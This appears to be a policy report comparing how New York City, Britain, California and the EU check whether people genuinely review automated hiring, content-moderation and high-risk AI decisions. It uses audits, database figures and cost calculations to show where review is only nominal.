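An employer can therefore say that a hiring manager weighs the score and the CV equally, and conclude that it need not conduct an audit or give notice. Two employers using the same software can have different duties, depending on how each describes its hiring process.

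An employer can honestly report that software counts for half of a hiring score, even when it determines almost the whole ranking. Suppose a manager adds the software's score out of 10 to her own rating of the CV out of 10. The two count equally, so the employer is exempt. But she has hundreds of CVs to read and rates nearly all of them 6 or 7. With those ratings, an applicant with a software score of 4 gets at most 11 points, while one with a software score of 6 gets at least 12.

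The volume of applications gives large employers a reason to rely on scores. In a comment on DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, the hospital group NYU Langone Health told the city that it received 368,536 applications for 12,796 posts in one year and needed data analytics to process them. Spending six minutes on each application would take about 36,900 hours, or a year's work for roughly 20 full-time employees. That would be a significant expense, but an organisation filling nearly 13,000 posts could probably afford it.

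In *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) analysed 46 public comments on the draft rule and interviewed 16 people who worked with the law, mainly auditors. Before the law took effect, civil society groups had often asked the city to drop "substantially assist" because employers could use it to declare themselves out of scope. Industry wanted to keep the phrase, and the city kept it. Groves and colleagues conclude that lobbying narrowed the definition until most companies considered their tools exempt.

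### What silence can mean

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents in autumn 2023. The students acted like job seekers and spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Only 11 employers had published both.

These numbers do not prove mass evasion, although they look like it. An employer with nothing on its website may not use such software, or may have sent its notices by email. It may have decided, rightly or wrongly, that the law does not cover its tool. It may never have heard of the law, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have commissioned an audit and hidden the result. Outsiders cannot tell these cases apart, a problem Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". They can count the employers that comply, but cannot work out what share of the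 others break the law.

They also emailed the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Some may have been right, but an applicant has no formal way to challenge that answer, and the reply contains nothing an outsider could check.

Some employers seemed confused about whether the law covered their tools. One published an audit with a long disclaimer saying that its tool was not covered. Others told applicants that they did not rely "solely" on software. That alone does not exempt a tool, because the law also covers one that outweighs every other factor.

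### What employers chose to publish

The audits that employers published were mostly favorable. Wright and colleagues found that only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. Yet auditors told Groves and colleagues that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule, and several said that clients had paid for an audit and then kept it private. Publishing a bad result gives lawyers evidence for a discrimination claim, while an employer that publishes nothing usually faces no penalty. Employers with biased tools therefore have the strongest reason to decide that the law does not apply to them.

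Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, in *Auditing the Audits* (2025), collected every audit they could find up to November 2024. After hundreds of hours of searching, they had 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, although an industry report says that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. (Much of that software may fall outside the law, so the gap does not measure evasion.)

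In this larger collection, 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. That is less of a contradiction than it seems, because one audit contains many ratios. If each of 20 ratios independently had the 2.3% chance that the earlier figures imply, 38% of audits would contain at least one low ratio:

1 − (1 − 0.023)^20 ≈ 0.38

In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios could fall below 0.8 if all the missing applicants belonged to the group in question, an assumption they accept is extreme. If the missing applicants resembled the known ones, the figure would be 28%. At least one audit tested a tool on scores from a random number generator, which does not show how the tool treats real people.

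Employers were also hard to track over time. The researchers found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, although the law requires a new audit every year. Some employers replaced the old report at the same web address, so only people who had saved a copy still had it.

Even a perfect set of audits would provide little information about human review, because an impact ratio measures which groups the tool favours, not whether a manager read the applications it ranked last.

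### One problem or at least 17

New York's State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law between July 2023 and June 2025. In a December 2025 report, the Comptroller called that enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

DCWP had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a blog post by a technology vendor. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, describe these as potential violations involving the quality of the companies' audits, the independence of the people who conducted them, the data and the publication of results. Timko and Schmidt write for a consulting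 firm that conducts such audits. One company can commit several violations, so the 17 may involve fewer than 17 companies.

The choice of companies matters more than the number, because DCWP took all 32 from researchers' lists of employers that had published audits. A review of this group could find bad paperwork, but it could not find an employer that had wrongly declared itself exempt.

DCWP otherwise waited for complaints, and it received two in two years. The state auditors made 12 test calls to the city's helpline, and only three reached the right place. One caller was told to complain to the employer. Applicants may not know that software scored them, so they would have made few complaints even if the helpline had worked.

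Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, had warned the city council that DCWP had no expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to enforce the law. She described its method as an "education-first approach". Wright and colleagues say that the law gives the agency no power to investigate proactively, whereas the Comptroller's office found that it could do so but rarely did.

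DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, proper records of them, and checks on whether employers renew their audits each year. It also said it would use interviews and software demonstrations in its investigations. These methods could reveal how managers use a score.

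But DCWP declined to study why complaints are so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints. It also would not commit to investigating all the potential violations the state auditors found. DCWP does not appear to have published which promises it has kept, so it is unclear how much has changed in practice. Meanwhile, the New York City Council has passed *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026), which orders a study of how these tools affect employees.

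The city has a similar weakness in tracking its own software. A state audit in September 2026 flagged the city's reliance on agencies to self-report the AI they use, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). The city answered that its latest annual report listed a record number of tools, but that number does not show how many tools were left out.

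### Whether the fines deter

A first violation of Local Law 144 costs up to $500 and later ones cost $500 to $1,500. Each day of using an unaudited tool counts separately, so the most an employer could owe for a year is about:

365 × $1,500 = $547,500

By the deterrence condition, evasion pays if it saves more than the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection. Assume that an audit and the related work cost $20,000 a year. The maximum fine then deters if the chance of detection is above 3.7%:

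$20,000 / $547,500 ≈ 0.037

An employer with a biased tool saves more than the audit fee by not publishing an audit. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle a federal case over software that rejected older applicants. If publishing a bad audit raised the chance of a similar payment by ten percentage points, staying silent would save the employer another $36,500 on average. The chance of detection would then have to exceed 10% for silence to cost more than publishing.

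The actual chance of being caught is probably far lower. If 1,000 employers were evading the law and the city caught one a year, each would face an expected fine of about $548, even at the maximum rate. If the city charged a caught employer with only one first violation, the fine would be $500, so a $20,000 audit would cost more than the fine even if detection were certain.

Employers could owe much more for missing notices. The law treats each failure to notify a candidate as a separate violation, and if the city counted every candidate, 10,000 missing notices at $500 each would come to $5 million. An auditor told Groves and colleagues that it was unclear whether fines apply per candidate. Settling that question might strengthen the law more than raising the daily fine, as long as someone looks for employers that send no notices.

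The law changed some employers' behaviour even without a credible threat of enforcement. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some stopped using AI hiring tools altogether, and one company told Wright and colleagues that it no longer used them for jobs in New York. But the effect was probably greatest among cautious employers, who were not the main concern.

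### How the British review worked

Britain's data protection authority, the ICO, approached employers to ask how they used hiring software. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, published in March 2026, describes this as voluntary engagement, "not an audit or investigation". The inspection was therefore mild, with no surprise visits or compulsory access to files, although the ICO reserved the right to act on serious breaches.

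According to the *Introduction* to its findings, the ICO looked for employers by searching the web and reading case studies in which more than ten software providers named their customers. Staff checked those employers' privacy notices and careers pages for signs of automated decisions, then picked employers that covered a range of industries, providers and hiring stages. In 2025 the ICO contacted 37 employers, holding video meetings with 16 and corresponding with the other 21.

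The employers explained how they used the tools, and some demonstrated what applicants and recruiters see. They handed over privacy notices, risk assessments and records of how they process data. Most said their software only supported human decisions, but the ICO concluded that 16 of the 37 were probably making solely automated decisions.

That is 43% of a group that the ICO selected because it was likely to use such tools, so it is weak evidence about British employers in general. The ICO also cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, that points the same way. In it, 37% of 1,000 HR and recruitment staff said that they automated rejections entirely. But Zinc sells services to recruiters, and its respondents may have meant different things by "automated".

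### Red, amber and green

The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes the usual arrangement. Software gives each applicant a "fit" score, and a hiring manager uses a dashboard to select people for the next stage. The employer concludes that a person makes the decision. But the ICO often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring applicants.

In the ICO's case study, the software marks each applicant red, amber or green. The manager can read everyone's answers and has been trained to review them all, but concentrates on the greens, reads some of the ambers and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats the rejection of the reds as solely automated, even though a person clicks the button to reject them.

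The same manager, using the same screen on the same day, can therefore make a human decision about one applicant and a nominal one about another. This makes averages especially misleading. ICO's *Key findings* gives the example of a company with about 10,000 applications for 100 roles. Suppose its software marks 1,000 applicants green, 2,000 amber and 7,000 red. The manager spends six minutes on each green, three minutes on half of the ambers and three seconds on each red:

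100 hours + 50 hours + 5.8 hours ≈ 156 hours

The 7,000 people marked red got three seconds each, although the average across all applicants was 56 seconds, which might pass for a quick but genuine first look.

The overall overrule rate would also look healthy. If all 100 hires come from the greens, the manager has turned down 900 people the software favoured, an overrule rate of 9% across all applicants. The overrule rate among the reds is zero. An inspector should therefore ask for times and overrule rates separately for each colour, especially for rejections.

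Recruiters and psychologists often help to design the scoring, but the ICO says that this is not enough human involvement, because they do it long before anyone applies and cannot change a particular result. The American judge in the *Weltman* debt collection case took roughly the opposite view.

One exemption remains fairly wide. The ICO does not regard a yes-or-no question about a fixed requirement, such as the right to work in Britain, as a decision, because the software only applies a rule. That is sensible for legal requirements, but an employer could also replace a score with a list of strict requirements and reject thousands of people without human review or any of the safeguards for automated decisions.

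### The choice employers now face

While the ICO was talking to employers, Parliament changed the law, and Articles 22A to 22D took effect on 5 February 2026. The ICO considers Article 22A's definition of a solely automated decision a clarification of its earlier guidance, so decisions still count as solely automated when managers barely look at low scorers. However, the new law made automation much easier to justify.

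Employers can now choose between two lawful arrangements. They can have a person genuinely consider every applicant at every stage where software scores them. Or they can let the software decide, tell applicants so and provide the new law's other safeguards, including human review on request.

In the example above, reading all 7,000 red applications for six minutes each would take 700 hours. At £20 an hour, that costs £14,000, or £140 per person hired. If the company automated openly and 2% of the red applicants asked for a half-hour review, the reviews would take 70 hours and cost £1,400. Glancing at all 7,000 applications costs about £117. Pretending to review them therefore saves nearly £13,900 compared with real review, but only about £1,300 compared with open automation.

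A country that wants a person to consider every applicant could not use this approach to reduce the temptation to pretend, because the cheap and honest alternative to pretending is to let software reject applicants.

The safeguards also work only if applicants use their rights. The ICO found that most privacy notices were too vague to tell people how software handled their application. Many employers already had procedures for challenging a decision, but applicants have little reason to ask for a human review if they believe they have had one.

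### California's definition

California has written a fuller test into its privacy regulations, which took effect in January 2026. The regulations cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in important matters such as hiring. A business avoids the rules on automated decisions only if the person involved knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Businesses already using such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply, so there is no enforcement record yet.

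The three definitions treat a red applicant, whom a manager rejects after a glance, as follows:

| | What counts as enough human involvement | The rejected red applicant |
|---|---|---|
| New York City | Other factors matter at least as much as the score, and the score does not overrule them | Covered if the manager relied only on the score, but the employer judges this for itself |
| Britain | A person with real influence considers whether the result is right | Solely automated |
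| California | A person understands the output, analyses it with other relevant information and can change the result | Automated, because the manager did not analyse anything else |

California's wording gives an inspector more to check than the word "meaningful" in the British statute. If a CV was relevant and the manager never opened it, the business would struggle to show compliance, whatever its policy says. But the regulations set no minimum review time, so a manager who opens every CV for two seconds could still claim to have analysed it.

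As written, all three definitions can cover the red applicant. New York's looser wording makes evasion easier, but the larger difference is who applies the definition. The city lets employers draw the legal conclusion that their software does not "substantially assist" them, while the ICO asked what managers saw and did and then drew the conclusion itself.

### What inspection found and what it cost

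DCWP reviewed documents from 32 companies that had already admitted to using the software, and found one problem. The ICO's review of 37 looked for employers that might not have admitted it, and found 16 that were probably automating decisions. The reviews concerned different laws, so their counts can't be used to directly compare how often employers cheat. But only the British approach could identify an employer that had wrongly treated itself as exempt.

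The ICO relied on what employers chose to show it and did not publish review times, overrule rates or logs. It did not examine whether anyone had unfairly lost out on a job. Its conclusion that 16 employers were "likely" to be automating decisions is therefore weaker evidence than the four-second timestamp in Bock's debt case. All 16 agreed to act on the ICO's recommendations, and it has asked them for evidence that they have done so. It announced no fines and did not name the employers, so their rejected applicants still do not know that software may have rejected them.

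The ICO's *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026) opened a consultation, which ran until 29 May, on draft guidance about automated decisions. The ICO did not publish the cost of its review of employers. If reviewing each of the 37 employers took 40 hours of staff time, the total would be 1,480 hours, or less than a year's work for one person. At £50 an hour, that would be £74,000, or about £4,600 for each of the 16 employers it found were probably automating decisions.

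Searching for self-reports took fewer resources than inspection, but the students in New York still spent up to 310 hours on it, assuming each checked four employers and spent half an hour on each. They could not establish that any of the employers that had published nothing had broken the law. Employers also have to pay for the audits, and applicants have to find and interpret them.

Self-reporting would be more useful if every large employer had to file a statement, including those that claim an exemption. Failing to file would then be a breach, and regulators could punish a false statement more easily than a debatable reading of "substantially assist". Employers could report facts, such as how many low-scoring candidates a manager advanced, instead of whether they think the law applies.

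Someone would still have to check the answers. Suppose 2,000 employers file statements and a regulator can inspect 40 a year. If it picks them at random, each has a 2% chance of inspection, and deterring an employer that saves $20,000 would take a $1 million fine. If software providers' customer lists narrow the search to 200 likely users, the chance rises to 20%, and a $100,000 fine is enough. New York's law already allows more than that for a year of daily violations.

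## Public reporting of automated content moderation

Since September 2023, the EU has run a public database in which online platforms report individual moderation decisions. Each entry records a restriction, such as a deleted photo or a suspended account, and labels the decision as fully, partially or not automated. Platforms have to report every restriction, whereas New York's employers can report nothing if they decide that the hiring law does not apply to them.

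The European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* shows that 367 platforms filed 3.8 billion entries in a recent six-month period and labelled 43% of them fully automated. That percentage is a poor measure of automation on social media because Google Shopping files the large majority of entries, almost all for product listings it has taken down, as Maynard notes in an analysis on a personal website.

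### How platforms divide the work

Large platforms run new posts through software that looks for copies of banned material and estimates how likely a post is to break a rule. The software removes the clearest violations itself and sends doubtful posts to human moderators, who also handle many of the posts that users report. A moderator looks at each post and chooses a rule and an action.

In February 2019 the journalist Casey Newton reported in *The Verge* on contractors in Phoenix, Arizona, who moderated Facebook. They spent less than 30 seconds on each item and reviewed up to 400 a day. Facebook's target was 95% accuracy, which auditors measured by rechecking 50 or 60 of the roughly 1,500 decisions a moderator made each week. That sample is too small to judge one person fairly. With 55 rechecks, three errors were enough to miss the target, and a moderator who was right exactly 95% of the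 time would miss it in about half of all weeks.

In 2020 Paul Barrett of New York University estimated that Facebook's 15,000 reviewers handled 3 million items a day, or 200 each. Mark Zuckerberg had acknowledged that reviewers got more than one in ten decisions wrong, which would mean over 300,000 mistakes a day.

Software now does much more of this work. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, said in June 2026 that AI did half of its content review. The 90% in that title may refer to workload rather than staff. *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (The News International, 2026), relaying a Financial Times report, describes a plan for AI to take over more than 90% of the review workload for specific content formats by the end of the year. If the remaining items are the hardest,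 reviewing them will take more than 10% of the staff.

Meta employees told the Guardian in November that some teams had shrunk to two-thirds or even half their former size (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). TikTok is also replacing moderators with AI (Elton, 2026, *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*). Layoffs at the two companies in Ireland and Spain have affected hundreds of workers, but the companies are also moving some of the work elsewhere (Israel, 2026, *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa*). The number of European jobs lost therefore does not show how many decisions have passed from people to software.

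### What the Digital Services Act requires

Five duties in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) make platforms disclose or limit automation:

- **Article 17:** A platform that restricts a user's content must send the user a statement of reasons, including whether it used automation to find the content or take the decision.
- **Article 20(6):** When a user complains about a decision, the platform may not decide the complaint solely by automated means. Qualified staff have to supervise.
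- **Article 24(5):** The platform must send its statements of reasons, without personal data, to the public database.
- **Article 37:** Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year.
- **Article 42:** These very large platforms must also report how many people moderate content in each official EU language.

Only Article 20(6) is a delegation cap. The Act lets platforms automate the original removal as long as they disclose it.

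The word "supervise" leaves room for evasion because it could mean that an employee reads each complaint or only oversees software that decides thousands of them. An American judge accepted something close to the second arrangement when he ruled for the Weltman law firm in a case about its debt collection letters. The Act also does not require platforms to publish moderators' accuracy targets or how long they spend on an item.

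### What one entry contains

The European Commission's *API and Schema*, the technical instructions for platforms, includes a sample entry. These are its main fields:

| Field | Sample value |
|---|---|
| Restriction | Access to the content disabled, account suspended |
| Type of content | Video, audio and synthetic media |
| Date of posting | 8 August 2023 |
| Date of decision | 8 August 2023 |
| Ground | Breach of the platform's terms |
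| Category | Cyber violence against women |
| Source | Trusted flagger (an officially recognised expert organisation) |
| Automated detection | No |
| Automated decision | Partially automated |

A text field explains the facts behind the decision. No field identifies the moderator, records how long the review took or shows whether the moderator disagreed with the software. The dates have no time of day, so nobody can use them to calculate how many seconds each case took.

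The database does not contain the post itself, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains, so outsiders cannot recheck the decision either. Researchers have to request access to the post through a separate procedure.

The platform chooses the automation label. The database rejects labels that are not among the permitted values, but it cannot check whether a label such as "partially automated" is true.

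When software recognises a known terrorist video and deletes it, the decision is clearly fully automated. The right label is less clear when software rates a post as 97% likely to be hate speech and a moderator clicks "remove" after three seconds. The platform could label that decision "partially automated" because the software recommended it, or "not automated" because a person decided and the software only found the post, a step the entry records separately. A regulator could not tell from either label whether the moderator read the post.

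### Entries that contradict the platforms' own reports

Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, tested how far the labels can be trusted. They collected all 630 million entries that eight large social media platforms filed for the second half of 2025 and compared them with the platforms' own transparency reports for the same period. Both sources should describe the same decisions, but they often disagree about automation:

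| Platform | Label in the database | Platform's own report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram | No decisions fully automated | Extensive automated moderation |
| Pinterest | 99% partially automated | Very high share fully automated |
| TikTok | 91% fully automated | Roughly consistent with the database |

The number of decisions also differs between the reports and the database. The eight platforms reported about 794 million actions taken on their own initiative for breaches of their terms, while the database has about 625 million. YouTube reported 30 million such actions on users' content but filed only 170,000 entries for them. X reported 20.9 million and filed none.

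*The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) examined 353 million entries from the database's first 100 days, and *Automated Transparency* (2024) examined 131 million from November 2023. According to Trujillo and colleagues, this earlier research had already found that X, Facebook and Instagram disclosed heavy use of full automation in their reports but not in the database. The contradictions remained after the EU introduced common reporting templates in July 2025.

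The Act lets platforms automate removals, so they have little to gain from passing off automated removals as human work. Many of the contradictions are therefore probably due to carelessness or different definitions. They are still a bad sign for a delegation cap that relies on similar labels, because the cap would give organisations a reason to mislabel decisions.

The time between posting and removal offers another check. X labelled nearly all of its roughly 220,000 entries "not automated", yet practically every decision came on the day of posting. The entries concern content that someone had reported. Suppose that posts arrive evenly around the clock and that 1% of decisions fall on the following day. The average delay would then be about 14 minutes:

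24 hours × 0.01 = 14.4 minutes

In that time, someone would have to see and report the post, and a moderator would have to review it. Trujillo and colleagues call the pattern implausible. Software may have made the decisions, or X may have entered the wrong dates. X labelled almost all of the content "synthetic media", which suggests that it didn't fill in the form carefully.

HateAid (2025), a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse, found highly uniform processing times on TikTok and X. It suspects that the platforms are automating decisions on a large scale without labelling them as automated. Uniform times are reasonable grounds for an inspection, although a team working through its queue in batches could also produce them.

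### Dividing decisions by moderators

The staffing figures under Article 42 should make it possible to check whether people could have made the decisions attributed to them. YouTube reported 6,024 moderators and filed 51.88 million entries for the second half of 2025. To test the most demanding case, assume that people made every decision, and that each moderator worked 125 eight-hour days:

51,880,000 / 6,024 / 125 ≈ 69 decisions a day

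480 minutes / 69 ≈ 7 minutes per decision

YouTube had enough staff on these figures, but its own report lists about 79 million actions, which reduces the time per action to 4.6 minutes. Both sources count only restrictions, not the posts that moderators reviewed and left alone. If moderators restricted one in ten of the posts they reviewed, they had about 28 seconds for each post.

The result therefore ranges from 28 seconds to 7 minutes, depending on what counts as a decision. The headcount is uncertain too, since YouTube gave no context for it. For the check to be useful, platforms would have to report how many items people reviewed, including those they left up, and how many hours the reviews took.

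The calculation also works in reverse. Pinterest's "partially automated" label covers about 167 million decisions. If a person had spent 30 seconds on each, the work would have taken:

167,000,000 × 30 / 3,600 ≈ 1.4 million hours

That is six months' work for about 1,400 full-time moderators. If Pinterest had far fewer, people cannot have looked at every item for that long. One innocent explanation is that a moderator judges one image and software then removes every copy. Anyone setting a numerical cap on AI decisions would have to specify whether removing 1,000 copies this way counts as one human decision or 1,000.

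A total can also hide shortages in particular languages. A platform with thousands of moderators may have nobody who can read a complaint in Latvian. Article 42 is meant to expose this, but platforms report the figures inconsistently:

- YouTube did not assign its moderators to languages.
- X reported slightly more English-speaking moderators than moderators in total.
- Meta's moderators work on both Facebook and Instagram, and those who cover languages such as Spanish also handle posts from outside the EU.

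The database also makes it optional to state a post's language, so even with perfect staffing figures, nobody could reliably calculate the number of decisions per person able to make them in each language.

### Whether speed protects users

Platforms argue that only software can act fast enough on billions of posts, and that a harmful post does most of its damage before a person could review it. Meta also says its newer AI systems make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and find 10% more violations, according to a statement that Harrison Dupré quotes.

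There is a strong case for acting quickly on material such as live-streamed violence, but automation does not guarantee speed. Trujillo and colleagues calculated that half of the posts in Pinterest's entries had been online for more than a year before Pinterest acted.

Meta's claim about accuracy is an average, and its employees told the Guardian that the systems struggle with nuance, particularly in languages other than English. Both could be right. Suppose human reviewers make mistakes on 10% of posts in every language. AI makes mistakes on 8% of English posts, which are four-fifths of the total, and on 11.5% of the rest:

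(0.8 × 8%) + (0.2 × 11.5%) = 8.7%

That is 13% fewer mistakes overall, even though speakers of other languages are worse off. The Act requires very large platforms to report the accuracy of their software by language, which should reveal such a gap. Of the eight platforms, only Facebook and Instagram reported this for all 24 official languages.

The overall accuracy figures are not very informative. Facebook reported that its software was 100% accurate, but also that it found only 52% of violations. Both can be true because most posts break no rules, so software that misses many violations can still be right about nearly every post. YouTube reported that its software found 0.15% of violations in users' content and 99.96% in advertisements. A gap that wide suggests that YouTube measured the two differently.

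Facebook also reported that 96% of the posts its software identified as violations really were violations. If that rate applied to all 172 million actions that Facebook took on its own initiative in those six months, about 7 million were mistakes. Users affected by these mistakes need a working appeals process.

Speed is a much weaker argument for automating appeals, because the post is usually already down. It still matters when someone complains that the platform left up a dangerous post they had reported. Human review is also affordable for a company of Meta's size. If users appealed 5% of Facebook's 172 million actions, and a person spent five minutes on each appeal, the work would take about 716,000 hours, or roughly 720 full-time employees.

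### What auditors and the Commission have done about appeals

Auditors have to examine how platforms handle complaints. The audit report that X (2024) published lists Article 20(6) as a separate obligation. KPMG, which also audits platforms, compared the audit reports and found that auditors gave the most negative opinions on content moderation duties, especially the rules on internal complaints. But Article 20 also covers how easy the complaint form is to use, among other things, so a negative opinion does not necessarily mean that software decided the complaints.

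The overall verdicts are even less specific. Tech Policy Press' *5 things to know about the Digital Services Act's first risk assessments* reports that every company except Wikipedia received a negative verdict in the first round of audits, although companies met more than 85% of the requirements on average.

DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) notes that some of the benchmarks auditors used to judge platforms' compliance came from the platforms themselves. A platform could, for example, define compliance with Article 20(6) as having a written policy that staff supervise complaints. It would then pass even if staff approved every outcome without reading it.

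Platforms also choose and pay their auditors. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) reports that X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, was relatively critical, and that X hired a different firm for the next round while the other platforms kept theirs. X may have had other reasons, but auditors can see that they might lose a client if they write a critical report.

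A bad audit does not force a platform to change. Scott and Jahangir (2026) report in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors in 2026, for the second year running, and that Pornhub again refused to check ages across its site. Some of the 2026 audits had not appeared by the start of December.

The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. In October 2025 it preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram users could not explain why they were appealing or submit evidence. On 30 November 2026 it made Meta's promised changes legally binding and gave the company four months to carry them out (European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). Users will be able to explain their appeal in a text box and attach up to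 three files, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026).

These changes give a reviewer something to consider, which the Cigna doctors and the New Jersey debt lawyer lacked. An inspector could also ask how often anyone opened the attached files before rejecting an appeal, although software can read attachments too. Stroebele Romero (2026) reports in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* that Martha Dimitratou, whose organisation Repro Uncensored monitors online censorship, wants Meta to explain who will examine the evidence and what part automation will play. The Commission has no open case about Meta's content moderation or complaint handling, although it says it may start one.

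On 3 December 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to protect users from scam advertisements. Its *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) lists "adequate training and resources" for human reviewers among the possible remedies. The Commission did not say how many reviewers would be enough or how long they should spend on each advertisement.

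## Logging duties under the EU AI Act

Platforms choose the automation labels they send to the EU's moderation database. The AI Act will instead require some AI systems to record events automatically as they run. These records would be harder for a company to slant, but most need not show whether a person reviewed anything.

### Which systems are high-risk

The logging duties apply to two groups of AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. The first is AI in regulated products, such as machinery, where a safety failure could injure someone. The second is AI for listed uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and courts and elections. Essential services include public benefits, credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance.

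Hiring software and credit scores are on the Act's high-risk list, but content moderation is not. Cigna's claim checks would probably fall outside it too, because the insurance entry covers risk assessment and pricing, not claims. The Act covers only software that "infers" how to produce its output, so a fixed points table like the Polish job centres' might not count as AI.

High-risk systems are legal, but they bring duties for the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it:

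- Under Article 12, the system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life.
- Articles 19 and 26(6) require the provider and the deployer to keep the logs they control for at least six months.
- Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. As Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, summarises, those people must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output, override it and stop the system.
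- Article 26(2) requires the deployer to choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority", in the wording that Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces.

None of these duties caps how much decision-making can be delegated to AI. Article 14 requires that someone be able to step in, but not that a person decide each case. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) calls a person a "gate" if the system needs their approval, and a "switch" if they can interrupt a system that otherwise runs by itself. An employee who approves 400 outputs an hour without reading them is still a gate, but lacks the capacity to intervene effectively that Article 14 requires.

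### The dates now in force

These duties were due to apply from August 2026 for the eight areas and from August 2027 for products. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it took effect on 27 July. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for the eight areas and from 2 August 2028 for products, according to *Agentic process evidence* (2026). The amending law is separate from the pending package that could have changed Article 22 of the GDPR.

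National authorities received their enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 but cannot yet use them to act on missing logs. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) explains that the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish technical standards on how to comply.

Older systems may be exempt for longer. In May 2026, before the amendments took effect, the European Commission said that the Act covers systems already on the market by 2 August 2026 only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change.

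### The exemption that providers grant themselves

A provider can take a system out of the high-risk group under Article 6(3) if the system meets one of four conditions. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains them:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by grade.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
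- It looks for patterns in past human decisions, and does not replace or influence those decisions without proper human review.
- It does preparatory work, such as finding the legal provisions that apply to a case.

The provider makes this assessment itself, much as New York employers decide whether the city's hiring law covers them. But the provider must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database, so inspectors will have a list of the companies that claimed the exemption, which New York's enforcers lacked. An authority can demand the assessment, reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules.

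The exemption never covers profiling, so most hiring and credit scores do not qualify. Software that recommends an outcome in a specific case does not count as preparatory. A provider also cannot qualify by splitting a system into modules that look harmless individually, because the draft treats modules that jointly influence a decision as one system.

Under the draft, human involvement has "no effect on the classification" of a listed use, and is relevant only as evidence that the software's own task is minor. Bauer reads the draft more narrowly, as refusing the exemption if the reviewer cannot in fact overturn the output. A lender that hires people to click "approve" might avoid Article 22 of the GDPR, but its credit-scoring software would remain high-risk under the AI Act.

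The guidelines are not binding. The consultation on them closed on 23 June. In *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026), Jones Day expected the Commission to publish a final version before the duties apply, but it does not appear to have done so yet.

### What the logs leave out

Article 12 requires logs that help identify risks and monitor how the system works. It specifies what the logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as searching for a suspect's face in security footage. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input led to a match and who verified the result. Logs for other systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, can comply without naming anyone who verified the result.

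*Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company that installed a logging tool to meet Article 12. Its engineers can trace what the AI did and diagnose errors, but the records identify only the customer organisation, not the person who checked the output. Recording that person's identity would mean changing the login and logging systems, and could conflict with data privacy.

Compliance tools may require more than the law does. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a framework for automated compliance checks, treats an operator's ID as a mandatory log field for high-risk systems in general. This is sensible, but the wording of Article 12 does not require it.

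Even a name would not prove that a review took place. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) points out that a record can satisfy the letter of the logging duty and still be useless for oversight. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* finds that companies often offer an organisational chart as proof of oversight. It recommends documenting the named reviewer, what that person may decide, what triggers an intervention and what happens when the system behaves abnormally.

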